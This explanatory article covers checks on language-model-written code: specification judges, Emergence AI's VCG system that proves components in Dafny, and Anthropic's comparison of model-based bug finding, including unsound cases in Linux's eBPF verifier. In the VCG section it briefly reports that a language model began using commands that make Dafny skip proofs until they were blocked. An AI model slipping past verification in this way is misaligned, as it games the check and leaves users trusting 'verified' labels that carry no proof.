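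At that rate, a judge would still remove many bad specifications. Suppose 300 of 1,000 specifications are faulty and the judge approves every correct one. It would also approve 77 faulty ones, so the share of faulty specifications would fall from 30% to about 10%. Some of those 77 would still lead to correct programs, because a correct program can satisfy a weak specification. But a valid proof against any of the 77 could not rule out a wrong program.

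The harm from the judge's misses depends on what its approval permits. If an approved specification goes straight to the prover, wrongly approving one is enough to cause a false accept. The risk is smaller if the judge can only raise objections and a specification must also pass test cases and human review before anyone relies on it. The judge's misses then don't weaken the other checks, though its false alarms take up reviewers' time.

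Where good test cases exist, they are a better way to choose among specifications than a learned judge's opinion. For at least 86% of the problems in *Verus-SpecGym*, one or more of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test case. The best single model did so for 77.8%. A system that collected a specification from each model and kept one that passed could gain about eight percentage points. Some of that gain might not be real, because selecting by test cases also favours specifications with faults the tests miss. Most ordinary projects don't have hundreds of adversarial test cases from contestants, and a learned judge is most useful in those projects.

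### Proving some parts and labelling the rest

Real programs often contain parts that a tool can't prove. Emergence AI's *VCG* describes a system that proves what it can and marks everything else as unverified. *VCG* is the company's own account of its product, although it includes several unfavorable results.

VCG splits a request into components. For each one, language model agents write the requirements, a formal specification, tests, and code with a proof in Dafny. If Dafny accepts the proof, Dafny's compiler translates the code into Python. If not, a language model writes the component in ordinary Python, and VCG labels it unverified and adds a warning that appears when the program runs. A file in the finished package lists which components have proofs.

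VCG labels a component as verified only if it has a proof and its compiled code also passes some example tests. The tests do not depend on the proof, and requiring both can only reduce the number of false accepts. Emergence AI also tried having the system compare the behaviour of several generated specifications and take a vote, but dropped this safeguard because it lowered the share of programs that passed the benchmarks.

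VCG used Claude Opus 4.7 and produced ten programs per problem:

| Benchmark | Problems | Programs that passed | Problems where the main function had a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 94.4% | 95% |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 81.3% | 95% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 228 | 60.8% | 70% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | 66.9% | 85% |

HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests. The drop from 94.4% to 81.3% suggests that some programs with accepted proofs were wrong. Vempaty and colleagues confirmed this by running hidden tests on fully certified programs.

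#### Why the proofs did not raise the pass rate

On the three harder benchmarks, a single request to the same model, with no proofs or retries, passed 14 to 16 percentage points more often than VCG. Emergence AI had expected VCG to match or beat a model working without verification.

The company mainly blames specifications that don't match the request, because the program must then be proved to meet the wrong requirements. It also suspects that the model had seen many of the benchmark problems in training, which would help it more when it wrote Python from memory. The gap narrowed by 9.4 points on hard LiveCodeBench problems published after mid-2024, which supports this suspicion, though the model may have seen those problems too.

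The company's breakdown of the failures suggests causes besides misread requirements. About 33% of the LiveCodeBench programs failed. Only about 3% of all programs gave a wrong output, while 12% stopped with a runtime error, 10% took too long, and 8% failed because the test software crashed or VCG produced nothing to test. Misread requirements would most naturally lead to wrong outputs, though they could also cause some runtime errors, for example if a precondition excluded valid inputs. The 10% that timed out suggest that code written to be provable, or translated from Dafny, may be slow. Those timeouts would be weak evidence of whether the programs give the right answers.

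#### What a label has to tell the user

The labels are VCG's most useful idea because they show the user where the guarantee stops, but they are only as reliable as the rule that assigns them. In an audit before release, Emergence AI found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted had postconditions that referred to nothing in their specifications. VCG now rejects such proofs, and all 6,169 verified components in the evaluation passed this binding test. Earlier versions of the system had to block commands that make Dafny skip a proof, because the language model had started using them.

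A label can also mislead when components depend on each other. Suppose `spread` subtracts a list's smallest element from its largest, but the function it uses to find the smallest has no proof. If that function returns the wrong value, `spread` returns a wrong answer despite its own valid proof. A user therefore needs to know which unverified components a verified one relies on. A runtime check on the unverified function's result would also help, since it could stop the program before `spread` uses a bad value.

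By the false-accept standard, VCG's verified label guarantees that the component satisfies its specification, provided Dafny and its compiler are correct. The component may still not meet the request, because a language model wrote the specification. The company acknowledges this and recommends ordinary code generation to anyone who only wants the highest pass rate.

Emergence AI also tried VCG on a customer's request for a 59-component program that analyses faults in semiconductor production. After several additions, the system no longer left any component as an empty stub, and all 334 automatic tests passed. The tests checked things like whether the code loads and whether each function exists. The company does not present them as evidence that the analysis is correct.

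### Finding broken rules that nobody wrote down

Most existing software has no formal specification, so a tool that looks for logic bugs often has to work out which rule the code should follow. In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to use language models for this. Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.

The test set was 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in four projects: the database SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the PNG library image-png. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. In one condition, they told the model, Claude Mythos 5, which rule the code broke.

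| Method | Bugs found when told the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | |
| Fuzzing with checks written by the model | 1 | |

Symbolic execution follows a program's paths using symbols in place of actual inputs, then uses a solver to look for values that break a rule. Symbolic execution and fuzzing, the more mechanical methods, both did worse than having a model read the code and reason about it. Fuzzing probably did worse because it finds a bug only if it happens to generate an input that triggers the bug and the model's check then flags the result as wrong.

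The comparison is too small to show whether review or informal proof is better, since a difference of one or three bugs out of 21 could easily be chance. Together, the two methods succeeded in 41 of 42 cases when the model knew the rule and in 19 of 42 when it did not. Even for a learned reviewer that never runs a proof checker, a clear statement of what the code should do mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

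Newer models need this help less. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have seen the fixes during training, which could explain some of the improvement. This is less likely to explain the 316 bugs outside the set that the models and methods found in old versions of the projects. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and the researchers are reporting the other 127.

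A reviewer that searches for bugs cannot approve code, so it can cause a false accept only if somebody treats finding no bugs as approval. Finding no bugs is weak evidence that the code is correct, because the model's better method missed 10 of the 21 known bugs when the model did not know the rule. False alarms take time, but a person can often check them by running the program on the suspicious input.

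Learned reviewers can also find faults in symbolic checkers. Linux lets users run small programs, called eBPF programs, inside its kernel once a built-in verifier accepts them as safe. Informal proofs by Claude exposed more than a hundred cases where this verifier's reasoning was unsound. Antipov describes one that had been there since 2020. The verifier relied on the rule that a certain kind of pointer, or memory address, is never zero, and wrongly applied it to 32-bit comparisons. A 64-bit address can be non-zero while its lower 32 bits are all zero, so comparing only those bits can give a result that the verifier treats as impossible. The verifier therefore accepted programs that read memory they should not, which let a local user gain extra privileges. Anthropic sent all of its findings to the kernel's developers, who have been releasing fixes.
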